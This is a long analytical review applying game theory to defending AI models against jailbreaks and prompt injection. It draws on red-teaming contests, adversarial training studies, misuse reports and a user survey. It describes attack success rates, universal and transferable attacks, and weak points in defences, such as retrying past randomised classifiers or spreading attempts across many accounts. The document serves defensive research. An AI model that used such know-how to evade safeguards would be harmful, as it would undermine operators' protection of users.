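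The test results confirm that these defenders are some way from equilibrium. A defender at MAGIC's equilibrium would never give an answer that its judge scores as unsafe, but the trained one did so for about a fifth of the disguised requests, as scored by the same judge used in its training. It did much worse in longer conversations. When an attack counted as a success if any of ten strategies worked, the success rate fell only from 94.9% to 85.4%. Even a defender at equilibrium could give unsafe answers that the judge mistakenly scores as safe.

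### Conversations as Stackelberg games

*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) models a whole conversation. In each round, the defender, as leader, commits to a response, and the attacker sees it before writing the next prompt. The conversation ends in a jailbreak, ends safely or is blocked. A jailbreak is worth 1 to the attacker and −1 to the defender, and the other outcomes are worth 0 to both.

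The solution is again subgame perfect, and in principle one can find it by working backwards from the end of the conversation. At each point the defender picks the response with the best final result, assuming the attacker will then play optimally. The model shows how a response that is safe now can help the attacker later. For example, steering the conversation towards a safer subject avoids an immediate jailbreak, but may allow a follow-up attack that a plain refusal would have prevented. However, the payoffs leave out legitimate users, so the full game has a trivial solution in which the defender blocks everything and gets 0, the best available score.

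The tree of possible conversations is too large to search, so Han and Zhu use a local version of equilibrium. They count a conversation as stable if the current prompt fails and the average success rate of small variations on it is close to zero. Their defender simulates an attacker, stores the prompts that led to jailbreaks, and blocks new prompts with similar meanings. In tests on DeepSeek-V3 with 200 queries, it cut the number of jailbreaks from 79.0 to 39.4 against their stronger simulated attacker. The local condition limits only the average success of the variations, so an attacker who finds the best one may still succeed.

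### The argument for planning against one attacker

None of these models includes the many kinds of people who use a public AI system, but there is still a good argument for modelling a single attacker. If that attacker wants exactly what the defender fears, a defence that limits the harm that attacker can do also limits the harm anyone else can do.

To see why, let L(x, a) be the defender's expected loss when it chooses strategy x and an attacker takes action a. Let v(x) be the largest such loss over all the actions an attacker could take. Real attackers may have other goals, make mistakes or choose at random, but each of them takes one of those actions, so none can cause an expected loss above v(x). If a share p_a of attacks uses action a, the average loss per attack is

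Σ p_a · L(x, a) ≤ v(x)

A defender who solves the zero-sum game chooses x to minimise v(x). The equilibrium loss is therefore the lowest limit on loss per attack that a defender can guarantee without knowing who the attackers are.

In the two-target example, the equilibrium coverage of A is 2/3, and the defender loses 4/3 on average whichever target an attacker picks. If a share q of the attackers choose A and the rest choose B, the average loss is

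q · 4/3 + (1 − q) · 4/3 = 4/3

The loss is the same for every q, whether the attackers study the defences carefully or pick a target by tossing a coin. But with equal coverage of both targets, the loss depends on q, so the defender has to know the population to predict the loss.

The best reason to model a single attacker is that the defender can use a calculation in place of information about the attacker population, which is hard to get. However, the defender may end up preparing for attackers much worse than the ones it actually has.

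### Where the bound fails

The bound depends on the modelled attacker having payoffs opposed to the defender's. Suppose the defender still loses 4 on A and 2 on B, but plans for an attacker who values a success at 2 on A and 4 on B. If x is the coverage of A, this attacker expects 2(1 − x) from A and 4x from B, which are equal at x = 1/3. In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender covers A with probability 1/3, the attacker chooses B, and the defender loses 2 × 1/3 = 2/3, which is less than 4/3. But if a different attacker chooses A, the defender loses 4 × 2/3 = 8/3, four times the equilibrium loss. A model of one attacker with particular preferences is therefore a poor guide to a population whose preferences differ.

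AdvGame avoids opposed payoffs because the defender learns very little from an attacker that only produces gibberish. However, this leaves AdvGame's attacker with no incentive to look for inputs that make the system useless, so a person who wants to disrupt a service might find failures that the training never covered.

The bound also requires the model to include every action that real attackers can take. If the two-target example had left out a third target, where a successful attack causes a loss of 3, that target would have no protection, and an attack on it would cause a loss well above the supposed limit of 4/3. A training attacker can leave such gaps because it reveals only the worst attack it found, which may not be the worst that exists. Its results are therefore only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues,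 2026) argues that an attacker's options can grow much faster than a defender with a fixed budget can cover them.

Known gaps in the training attackers suggest that this is a practical problem. Paulus and colleagues restrict AdvGame to attacks in readable language, and its Qwen defender did slightly worse than Self-RedTeam on inputs that people can't read. Wen and colleagues report that their attacker's exploration depends heavily on the examples it was given first. Wallace and colleagues note that people may find classes of attack that GPT-Red misses, and that it has had less training on images, longer conversations and jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 did very well against GPT-Red's prompt injections, but the UK AI Security Institute kept finding universal jailbreaks for it. None of these games includes the evidence about real use needed to tell how often ordinary attackers find such gaps.

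The bound applies to each attack, so total harm can still grow with the number of attacks. At 4/3 per attack, the limit is 40 for 30 attacks and 4,000 for 3,000. A guarantee of no unsafe answers would hold for any number of attackers, but with a low failure rate, more attempts can still produce more successes. If attackers as good as GPT-Red made 100,000 attempts on GPT-5.6 and 4% worked, there would be 4,000 successes. The defender may also affect the number of attacks. An identity check that discouraged half of all attackers would halve total harm even if the loss per attack stayed the same, but a defender who looked only at the equilibrium would see no reason to add one.

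## Who attacks deployed AI systems

A defender who plans for one attacker with opposed payoffs gets a limit on the loss per attack, whoever the real attackers are. To predict actual losses, or to do better than that limit, the defender has to know something about the attackers. In the standard security game, attackers all want the same thing, know the defence, choose the best attack available and act alone. Competitions, conversation logs, a survey and companies' reports of misuse provide some evidence on these assumptions, but none covers a representative sample of attackers.

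### Two public competitions

The most detailed data come from Gray Swan, a security company whose online platform lets people compete for prizes by attacking AI models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long challenge in which participants tried to make AI agents break their rules in simulated jobs, such as shopping for a customer. Participants could write to the agent directly or use prompt injection, hiding instructions in material the agent would read. A later contest, the indirect prompt injection arena, allowed only hidden instructions. Participants had to make the agent carry out a particular harmful action and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in its final answer to the user (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*).

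| | 2025 agent challenge | Indirect prompt injection arena |
|---|---|---|
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | About 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Attempts per participant | About 900 | 585 |

The success rates are similar but hard to compare, because the contests used different models and definitions of success. Zou and colleagues also report a success rate per user session for the 2025 challenge. It is much higher, at 12.7%, because one session can include many attempts. The per-session rate was 27.1% for hidden instructions and 5.7% for direct messages.

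In the later contest, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The low rate didn't make Opus 4.5 safe, because participants made about 12,000 attempts on it and succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds.

The 50 most active participants, 11% of the total, made about 88% of the attack attempts, or roughly 4,800 each, compared with about 80 each for everyone else. The 50 most successful participants also had about 88% of the successes. If these were mostly the same people, they succeeded about as often per attempt as the others did, and had more successes because they made more attempts.

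In the formula for average loss, Σ p_a · L(x, a), each p_a is group a's share of attacks. A group that is 11% of the people can account for 88% of the attacks, so a defender who set p_a by counting people would give that group far too little weight.

For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts. The curves would have flattened if participants had been using up a small stock of weaknesses, and steepened if they had been learning quickly. Some did steepen for a while, which Dziemian and colleagues think may reflect participants finding effective strategies and reusing them. Steady growth doesn't show that the supply of weaknesses is endless, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates and counted a slightly altered copy of a successful attack as a new success.

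Dziemian and colleagues also tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had beaten robust models usually worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5, though 25% to 64% of them worked on more vulnerable models. The 2025 challenge showed the same general tendency.

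An attacker can practise on an open model indefinitely without anyone noticing, but this may not help much against the most robust systems. Operators of weaker systems are worse off, because they are exposed to attacks developed against stronger ones. These findings should be treated with caution, because forty-four attacks is a small sample and participants could adapt an attack from one model to another during the contest, which may have made attacks look more transferable than they are.

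Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. A larger one, with $300,000 in prizes, opened in October. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work because attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The platform still has a community of about 15,000 people, which Fredrikson credits to the company's efforts to keep them engaged. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Results from different years therefore reflect changes in the participants as well as the models.

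Contests also differ in how hard people try. In a challenge that Willison (2026) describes, about 2,000 people tried to make an AI assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 leak a secret by emailing it. All 6,000 attempts failed. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to work, this result would make a success rate above 0.05% unlikely. But participants averaged three attempts each, compared with 585 in the arena, so the challenge mostly tested the model against casual attackers.

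### Do attackers want the same thing?

In the competitions, the organisers chose the goals and paid people to pursue them, so the results don't show who attacks deployed systems. The best evidence about ordinary users comes from a survey in June and July 2024, reported in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025). The survey screened 3,270 UK adults, chosen to be representative in age, gender and ethnicity, and questioned 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. It asked whether they had ever tried to get an answer that the chatbot had at first refused to give, and avoided the word "jailbreak", which many users wouldn't apply to themselves.

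Of the 906 regular users, 231 (about one in four) had tried to get past a refusal, roughly half of them once and half several times. Since about 36% of those screened were weekly users, this suggests that around 9% of UK adults had tried by mid-2024.

Among the users who attacked the chatbot, 129 wanted to explore its limits, 121 wanted entertainment and 120 wanted specific information; 103 had more than one of these motives. One person was writing a book and wanted help with a gory scene. Another thought that the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. A user like that counts as an attacker in the broad sense, but the safeguard may have blocked the request by mistake.

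Men were about twice as likely as women to have tried (32% against 16%), and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about chatbots were also more likely to have tried. However, a regression that included age, gender and technical knowledge couldn't reliably predict who had tried, so a defender probably couldn't identify likely attackers from this kind of information.

The survey is much less informative about malicious users. The questionnaire listed the three common motives as options, and respondents with any other motive had to write it in. Few people would admit in a survey, even an anonymous one, that they were planning a crime. The result is good evidence that many people test safeguards out of curiosity, but a defender can't learn from it whether one attacker in a hundred or one in a million intends serious harm.

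Companies' reports of misuse describe the opposite end of the population. OpenAI has published such reports since February 2024, and by October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The networks it reported in 2026 had several quite different goals:

- **Money.** In August, OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* lists romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police scams among its activities.
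- **Political influence.** OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June, covers two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China. One produced comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity prices. In August the company banned a group from Russia that promoted a supposed community of experts based in Israel, and OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* followed in October with one Russian and one Iranian operation.
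- **The model itself.** OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September, describes an attempt at distillation that was aimed at the private reasoning its models produce before they answer.

These goals lead attackers to seek different outputs. Someone copying a model wants its private reasoning on as many problems as possible, while a scammer wants convincing messages. A request for a friendly message or a comment about electricity prices may look harmless, so the model may have no reason to refuse it. A defender would then detect the misuse only from patterns of activity across accounts, and would respond by banning them, as OpenAI did in these cases. A test that measures how often a model refuses harmful requests would miss such attackers.

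The reports don't show how common each goal is. OpenAI can only describe operations that it noticed, and it chooses which of those to publish. Influence campaigns by foreign governments may be overrepresented because they are of obvious public interest. A reported case can also do little harm. The Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August was unusually elaborate, but *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) concludes that it seems to have reached relatively few people.

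### How much do attackers know?

Contest participants had some of the knowledge that an attacker has in a Stackelberg game. In the prompt injection arena, they could read the conversation that came before their attack, they knew which action the agent had to take, and they could see which tools it had already used. The organisers hid the names of the models. Dziemian and colleagues think real attackers would usually know less and would have to guess what the agent was doing and what tools it had.

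Participants in the contest learned less about deployed systems than real attackers can, because the organisers asked companies to turn off the filters and classifiers that normally surround their models. The success rates therefore describe the models alone. They may be too high for a deployed system, where a classifier would have stopped some of the attacks. But participants had only one turn to influence the agent, and a real attacker who could adapt to its replies might do better.

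Even with all this information, participants mostly didn't know which attacks would work. They could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted about a quarter of their attempts. Only 13% of those submissions succeeded. Some may have submitted doubtful attacks just in case, but they often seemed unable to tell a success from a failure even after seeing the response.

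A successful attack also didn't always work a second time. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated attacks on the models those attacks had originally beaten, the success rate was at least 50% for the Claude and GPT models and for some of the weaker ones, so up to half of the repeats on these models could have failed. An attacker who has found a working input has therefore overcome much of the defence, but the remaining coverage may be well above zero. Some first successes were presumably lucky, and the attacker can't tell which ones from a single trial.

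Ordinary users know much less. Of the 834 people who answered Grosse and Ebert's question about refusals, 58% had never had a chatbot refuse a task. These users had no direct experience of a chatbot's limits, so they could hardly be responding to those limits.

An attacker's knowledge depends on how many attempts they make. Suppose that 0.5% of attempts against a model succeed, as with Opus 4.5. Someone who makes 80 attempts, the average among the less active participants, can expect 0.4 successes and will often see none. Someone who makes 4,800 can expect 24, which is enough to compare one kind of attack with another. The Stackelberg assumption is reasonable for the most persistent attackers, who make most of the attempts, but it poorly describes the much larger number of people who try a few times and give up.

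Persistent attackers could also learn things the defender doesn't know. In the standard game, the defender knows its own coverage, but the operator of an AI system has to estimate it by testing. An attacker who has spent weeks on one narrow task may have a better estimate for that task than the operator does.

### Do they choose the best attack?

Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts in the arena into 27 broad approaches, and most attempts combined several. The approach with the highest success rate, 4.3%, appeared in only 5% of attempts. The most common approach appeared in about half of attempts and succeeded 3.5% of the time. Another appeared in 13% of attempts but succeeded only 1.9% of the time.

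Participants clearly didn't settle on the approach with the highest average success rate, but they may still have chosen reasonably. What worked well for coding agents was usually different from what worked for other agents, so a participant may have picked the right approach for the scenario at hand. Some approaches may also take less effort. The five most common approaches all had success rates between 3.0% and 3.6%, so a participant would have needed a great many attempts to work out which was best, and would have gained little from knowing.

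Attackers' choice of model is a simpler test of whether they go where protection is weakest. In the arena, Gemini 2.5 Pro received about 19,600 attempts and Opus 4.5 about 12,000, although an attempt on Gemini was 17 times as likely to succeed. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and the number had no clear relation to how vulnerable the model was. At Gemini's average success rate, the 12,000 attempts on Opus would have produced about 1,000 successes instead of about 60.

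Contest rules could explain much of this. The 2025 challenge, for example, had prizes for speed and for being the first to break something, as well as for the total number of successes. Under such rules, one success against a robust model can be worth more than another success against a weak one. Participants may have been responding sensibly to the prizes, so the contests are a doubtful guide to how attackers without prizes would divide their effort. Laboratory experiments, in which the researcher sets the payoffs, are better suited to that question.

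Outside contests, attackers can also choose between companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese influence operator used more than one AI model, and that such groups usually combine AI with older tools, such as websites and social media accounts. The best attack may be to use another company's model for the step that the first model refuses. The refusal would look like a success in the first company's records, even if the harm still happened.

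Conversation logs roughly show how much effort ordinary attackers make. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) draws on 2.2 million conversations from six public datasets. Most of the conversations came from general chatbot users, but two datasets came from red-teaming events at the hacker convention DEF CON. The paper compares a sample of about 104,000 conversations on twelve measures of complexity, such as length, variety of vocabulary and how much the text can be compressed.

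Jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary conversation. Creo and colleagues measured the difference with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random item from one group scores higher than a random item from the other, minus the chance that it scores lower. It is 0 when neither group tends to score higher and 1 or −1 when the groups don't overlap. The average across 36 comparisons was 0.016, and the largest difference was in length, with a delta of 0.20. If there are no ties, a random successful jailbreak is longer than a random ordinary message about 60% of the time. The complexity of users' messages also stayed roughly the same over time.

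Creo and colleagues conclude that there is a practical limit to how sophisticated human jailbreaks get. The evidence is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests, mainly because of how they identified jailbreaks. They counted a conversation as an attempt if software rated the user's words as toxic, and as a success if the reply was toxic too. By this definition, about 5% of the conversations were attempts, and a third of those succeeded. But the definition would also count an insult as an attempt and a polite, carefully disguised request for help with a cyberattack as ordinary conversation. This method probably misses the most skilful attacks, and counting those as ordinary conversations would make attempts and ordinary conversations look more alike.

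Complex language isn't a reliable sign of skill, because a short message may be the result of days of testing and anyone can paste in a long one that somebody else wrote. The logs support the more modest claim that most people who say offensive things to chatbots don't write elaborate prompts. This fits the survey, in which many people were just curious, and the email challenge, in which people made three attempts on average.

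### Do they act alone?

The arena offers unusually clear evidence about individuals. Dziemian and colleagues found five universal attacks by grouping successful attacks with nearly the same wording and keeping the groups that worked in at least three scenarios.

| Scenarios in which the group worked | Models | Attacks in the group | People who wrote them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 9 | 63 | 1 |
| 8 | 5 | 11 | 1 |
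| 7 | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 19 | 9 |

Four participants, fewer than 1% of the total, produced the four groups of attacks that worked in the most scenarios. If they hadn't entered and nobody else had found the same attacks, Dziemian and colleagues would have found only one universal attack, which worked in three scenarios, compared with 21 for the widest group. A contest with a random half of the same participants would have had only a 50% chance of including the person who produced the widest group. The worst attack a contest finds therefore depends much more on who enters than the average success rate does.

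These people may have worked alone because they were competing for a prize, which gave them good reason to keep a successful attack secret until the contest was over. Outside contests that incentive disappears, and people may gain status or enjoyment from publishing what they found. The nine people behind the fifth group may have copied one another or started from the same well-known technique, as Dziemian and colleagues suggest.

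Misuse reports show many more attackers working together. The distillation campaign that OpenAI stopped was coordinated, and the influence operations ran clusters of accounts. But groups are probably easier to find than a single user who succeeds once, because several accounts doing the same thing form a pattern, so the reports likely overstate the share of misuse that comes from groups.

A scam operation with a hundred accounts and one purpose is a single attacker in the game, like Ma and colleagues' red team, so coordination complicates the theory less than it might seem to. The defender, though, has to count attempts per attacker rather than per account. If the hundred accounts make 50 attempts each, one attacker has made 5,000 attempts, but a safeguard that looks for unusually persistent users will treat the accounts as a hundred fairly casual users. Banning one account would remove only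 1% of the attacker's capacity.

A single-attacker model is harder to apply to people who have different goals but use each other's discoveries. The person who wrote the widest universal attack needed a lot of skill or persistence, but the 63 versions differ very little, so someone with much less of either could probably adapt one to a new task. A hobbyist with no wish to defraud anyone might find such an attack for fun and post it online, where a scammer who may be unable to find one could copy it. A defender who assessed the two separately would underestimate their combined harm, because neither would be especially dangerous alone.

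## Attackers with different goals

A scammer and a bored hobbyist respond differently to the same safeguards, so a defender who knows the mix of attackers may be able to improve on the worst-case plan. The usual model is the Bayesian Stackelberg game, in which the leader (the defender) knows only the probability of each follower type, or kind of attacker. In the basic game, the types differ only in their payoffs, and every type still picks the best attack available.

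Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, define it as a Stackelberg game with one extra step. After the defender commits, chance draws the attacker's type θ from a list, with probability p_θ, and the attacker then plays a best response for that type. The probabilities p_θ form the defender's prior, meaning its beliefs before any attack arrives. In a security game, the defender's problem is

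max over x of Σ p_θ · U_d(t_θ(x))

where the sum runs over the types and t_θ(x) is the target that type θ likes best when the coverage is x. There is only one x, because the defender can't see who is attacking, but each type has its own t_θ. The same formula describes a population of attackers if p_θ is type θ's share of all attacks.

### A second type in the two-target example

In the two-target example, a successful attack was worth 4 to the attacker on A and 2 on B, and the defender lost the same amounts. If that attacker is type 1, there could also be a type 2, who has little use for help with cyberattacks and values a success at 1 on A and 5 on B. The defender still loses 4 on A and 2 on B, whichever type attacks.

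With coverage x on A and 1 − x on B, type 1 still attacks A until x reaches 2/3. Type 2 expects 1 − x from A and 5x from B, and switches to B as soon as x passes 1/6. Between these two values, type 1 attacks A and type 2 attacks B. If q is type 2's share of attacks, the expected loss is

(1 − q) · 4(1 − x) + q · 2x = 4(1 − q) + (6q − 4)x

When q is below 2/3, the last term is negative and more coverage of A reduces the loss, so the defender should raise x to 2/3, as in the original example. When q is above 2/3, more coverage of A increases the loss, so the defender should lower x almost to 1/6. The defender shouldn't leave this range. If x were below 1/6, both types would attack A and the loss would be at least 10/3. If x were above 2/3, both would attack B and the loss would be more than 4/3.

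With x just above 1/6, the expected loss is about 10/3 − 3q, where q is type 2's share of attacks. At a 90% share, that is 0.63 per attack, compared with 1.33 for the worst-case plan. When q is above two-thirds, the worst-case plan loses an extra 3q − 2 per attack, which is 0.70 at a 90% share. When q is two-thirds or less, it loses nothing extra, so the defender has no reason to change the plan even if type 2 makes a fairly large majority of attacks.

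The failures also change, which the lower average does not show. The table shows 1,000 attacks, 900 of them by type 2, assuming that type 1 attacks A under both plans.

| | Coverage of A is 2/3 | Coverage of A is just above 1/6 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes on A | 33 | 83 |
| Successes on B | 600 | 150 |
| Total loss | 1,333 | 633 |

Successful cyberattack requests more than double under the new plan, which is better only because the defender counts one of them as no worse than two successes on B. If the attackers' preferences stayed the same but the defender's loss from a success on A were more than about 12, covering A slightly more than two-thirds of the time would again be better.

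A defender who could tell the types apart, which identity checks and levels of access attempt to do, would do better still. It would cover A two-thirds of the time against type 1 and just over one-sixth of the time against type 2, for an expected loss of 0.43 at a 90% share. But each type would gain by posing as the other. Type 1's expected gain would rise from 4/3 to 10/3, and type 2's from 5/6 to 10/3. A defender can try to design a set of strategies, one for each declared type, so that no attacker gains by lying, but *Generalized Principal-Agency* (2022) proves that finding a good set is as hard to approximate as finding a good single commitment.

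### Solving games with many types

The two-type example has four possible combinations of responses. At a 90% share for type 2, they compare as follows.

| Type 1 attacks | Type 2 attacks | Coverage of A that produces this | Lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | Up to 1/6 | 3.33 |
| A | B | 1/6 to 2/3 | 0.63 |
| B | A | None | |
| B | B | 2/3 or more | 1.33 |

The same procedure works for any number of targets and attacker types. The defender first assumes which target each type will attack. Each type must prefer its assumed target, which gives a set of linear inequalities in the coverages. The defender's expected payoff is also linear in the coverages, so finding the best coverage is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. The defender solves one program for each combination of assumed targets, discards the combinations that no coverage can produce, and keeps the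 best result.

The difficulty is that Q targets and L attacker types give Q^L combinations of target choices, so 5 targets and 10 types give almost 10 million. With two targets and a single unit of protection, each type has only one point at which it switches targets, so at most 11 of the 1,024 combinations for 10 types can occur.

Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2006 that finding the best commitment in a Bayesian Stackelberg game is NP-hard, so no method can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the game unless P = NP. Approximation doesn't help much. Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala show in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a share of the best payoff much larger than one divided by the number of attacker types. The crude method of picking a type at random and playing the best strategy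 against it alone already guarantees that share, which is a tenth of the best payoff when there are ten types.

These results concern the hardest cases, and practical solvers often do far better. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, introduced DOBSS, which replaces the long list of linear programs with one larger program. For each type θ and target t it has a variable y_θ(t), which is 1 if that type attacks that target and 0 otherwise. In terms of coverages, the program is

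maximise Σ_θ p_θ · Σ_t y_θ(t) · U_d(t)

subject to Σ_t y_θ(t) = 1 for each type, and

0 ≤ a_θ − U_a^θ(t) ≤ (1 − y_θ(t)) · M for each type and target

Here U_a^θ(t) is type θ's expected payoff from attacking t, a_θ is the payoff from its best target, and M is a very large number. The left-hand inequality ensures that type θ's payoff from any target is at most a_θ. For the target that type θ attacks, the right-hand side is zero, so the payoff must equal a_θ and the target is a best response. For the other targets, M makes the right-hand side so large that the inequality has no effect.

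The objective multiplies y_θ(t) by the coverage, so it isn't linear. DOBSS replaces each product with a new variable and adds constraints that keep the two equal. This leaves a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. It has only Q × L yes-or-no variables. In the worst case a solver still has to examine all Q^L combinations, but it can usually rule out large groups of them at once.

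Paruchuri and colleagues tested DOBSS on a game in which a patrol protects houses from several types of robber. With four houses, two older methods could solve games with only five types within 30 minutes, while DOBSS solved games with 14 types in 400 seconds or less. DOBSS became the core of ARMOR at Los Angeles airport, so the first major deployment already allowed for more than one type of attacker.

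Later solvers could handle more attacker types. Yin and Tambe (2012), in *A Unified Method for Handling Discrete and Continuous Uncertainty*, report that earlier methods couldn't handle more than about 50 types, even with five actions per player. Their solver, HUNTER, assigns targets to one type at a time and calculates the highest payoff the defender could still get. If that is less than a payoff already found, HUNTER abandons that branch of the search. In their experiments, HUNTER was orders of magnitude faster than the best existing methods.

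These limits may not matter much for an AI company. Attackers motivated by curiosity, fraud, political influence or copying the model make up only four types, and a few dozen types would allow for a lot of detail. The company is more likely to struggle to work out what each type wants.

### When payoffs are uncertain

The plan in the two-type example depends heavily on type 2's payoffs. It works because an attacker who values B five times as much as A slightly prefers to attack B when the coverage of A is just above 1/6. If some of these attackers value A a little more than the defender thinks, they will attack A, which has little protection.

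Suppose each type 2 attacker still values B at 5 but values A anywhere from 0 to 2 with equal likelihood, so the average is still 1. With x just above 1/6, nearly half of the type 2 attackers now prefer A, and at a 90% share the expected loss is almost 2, well above the 1.33 of the worst-case plan. The best coverage of A is now 2/7, just enough to send every type 2 attacker to B, which gives an expected loss of 0.80. Uncertainty about payoffs raises the loss by only 0.17 if the defender plans for it, but by about 1.35 if they plan for the average attacker.

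Kiekintveld, Marecki and Tambe built a general model of this kind in *Approximation Methods for Infinite Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2011). They replace each attacker payoff with a probability distribution, which amounts to having infinitely many attacker types. The distributions determine how likely an attack on each target is under any given coverage, and the defender chooses the coverage with the best expected result. Computing this exactly isn't feasible, so they approximate it. One method samples types, treats them as equally likely and solves the resulting finite game. Another starts with no coverage and repeatedly adds a small amount to the target where it helps the defender most. In their experiments, models with only a few types generally led to poor plans, as in the example above.

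### Adding legitimate users

The two-type example leaves out legitimate users, whose harmless requests can look like attacks. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings Under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) includes them in a model of spam and fraud detection. The same mathematics applies to a classifier that screens requests to a language model.

In their game, a fraction p_a of all inputs are attacks. The rest come from legitimate users, who send input v with probability P_0(v) whatever the defender does. An attacker of type i, who appears with probability p_i, chooses an input to send. If the classifier misses it, the attacker gains U_i^u(v) and the defender loses the same amount. If the classifier detects it, the attacker loses U_i^d(v) and the defender gains that. Flagging a legitimate input costs the defender C_fa(v). If π(v) is the probability that the classifier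 flags input v, the defender's payoff is

− p_a · (attackers' average gain) − (1 − p_a) · Σ_v C_fa(v) · P_0(v) · π(v)

The defender has no budget. It could flag everything, and only the cost of false alarms stops it.

To find the best rule, the defender first decides on the most that each type may expect to gain, G_i. Type i's expected gain from input v is U_i^u(v) − π(v) · (U_i^u(v) + U_i^d(v)). Keeping this at or below G_i requires

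π(v) ≥ (U_i^u(v) − G_i) / (U_i^u(v) + U_i^d(v))

The defender computes this minimum for every type and flags v with probability π(v), which is the largest of these minimums, or zero if they are all negative. A higher probability would add false alarms without lowering the limits on what attackers can gain. The defender therefore has to choose only one number for each type, the limit on that type's gain, however many possible inputs there are. To decide which inputs to flag, the defender draws a random threshold between 0 and 1 and flags every input whose π(v) is at least that high.

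Roussillon and Loiseau illustrate the rule with a dataset of 284,807 card transactions, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. They replaced the real fraudsters with a modelled thief who gains the transaction amount if undetected and nothing otherwise. The best rule flagged €700 payments about 90% of the time when blocking an honest customer cost the bank 0.6% of the transaction, and about 10% of the time when it cost 7.4%. By the formula, the thief could expect to gain about €70 in the first case and €630 in the second, and payments below those amounts would always go through.

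Detection falls so steeply because honest transactions outnumber fraudulent ones by about 580 to 1. A safety classifier has the same problem. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack, and a certain kind of request makes up 10% of attacks but only 1% of harmless traffic. Out of 100,000 requests, 10 attacks and 999 harmless requests will be of this kind. Flagging them all is worthwhile only if stopping one attack matters at least about 100 times as much as avoiding one false alarm. It may matter that much when the attacker wants help with a biological weapon, but probably not when the attacker wants rude jokes.

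At equilibrium, if the classifier flags an input only some of the time, attackers use that input just often enough to make flagging it worth the false alarms. They can therefore use an input more often if many legitimate users send it too. Roussillon and Loiseau show this effect with two types of attacker who have opposite goals. The type whose preferred inputs were common among legitimate users did much better than the type whose preferred inputs almost nobody else sent. A type also gained by being rare, because the defender had less reason to accept false alarms to stop it. For an AI company, this suggests that classifiers will work best against requests that hardly anyone makes innocently, and worst against requests such as searching for software flaws, which security teams do every day.

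In this game, the defender loses whatever an attacker gains, although the amounts can vary from type to type. In the two-type example, by contrast, type 2 values B at 5 while the defender loses only 2. Assuming that gains and losses match makes the game much easier to solve, since a single linear program is enough. The assumption is reasonable for stolen money, but it doesn't fit someone who breaks a chatbot's rules for fun and gains something the company doesn't lose.

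The random threshold also works less well when attackers can retry. If the classifier flags an input 90% of the time and draws a new threshold for each request, an attacker who sends the input ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through at least once. The defender would have to keep the same threshold for each user or respond to repeated flags.

### Where the prior comes from

Both games need a prior, but there is no obvious source for one. For airports and flights, planners relied on experts. *Robust Bayesian Methods for Stackelberg Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Marecki and Tambe, 2010) describes their input as the best intelligence available but says the resulting models were still very uncertain. An AI company has more data, but none of the surveys, contests and misuse reports gives the share of attacks that each type of attacker makes, which the formula requires.

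A defender who knows each type's payoffs can also learn the types' shares from how attackers behave. In a method from Letchford and colleagues, the defender holds its coverage on one side of a type's switching point long enough to measure the attacks on each target, then moves to the other side. The fraction of attacks that changes target is that type's share. The two-target example is simpler, because at any coverage between 1/6 and 2/3 the fraction of attacks on B is type 2's share. A defender who covers A 60% of the time would lose between 1.2 and 1.6 per attack while learning, whatever the mix. Letchford and colleagues doubt that this kind of learning is practical in security work, where mistakes made along the way may do too much damage.

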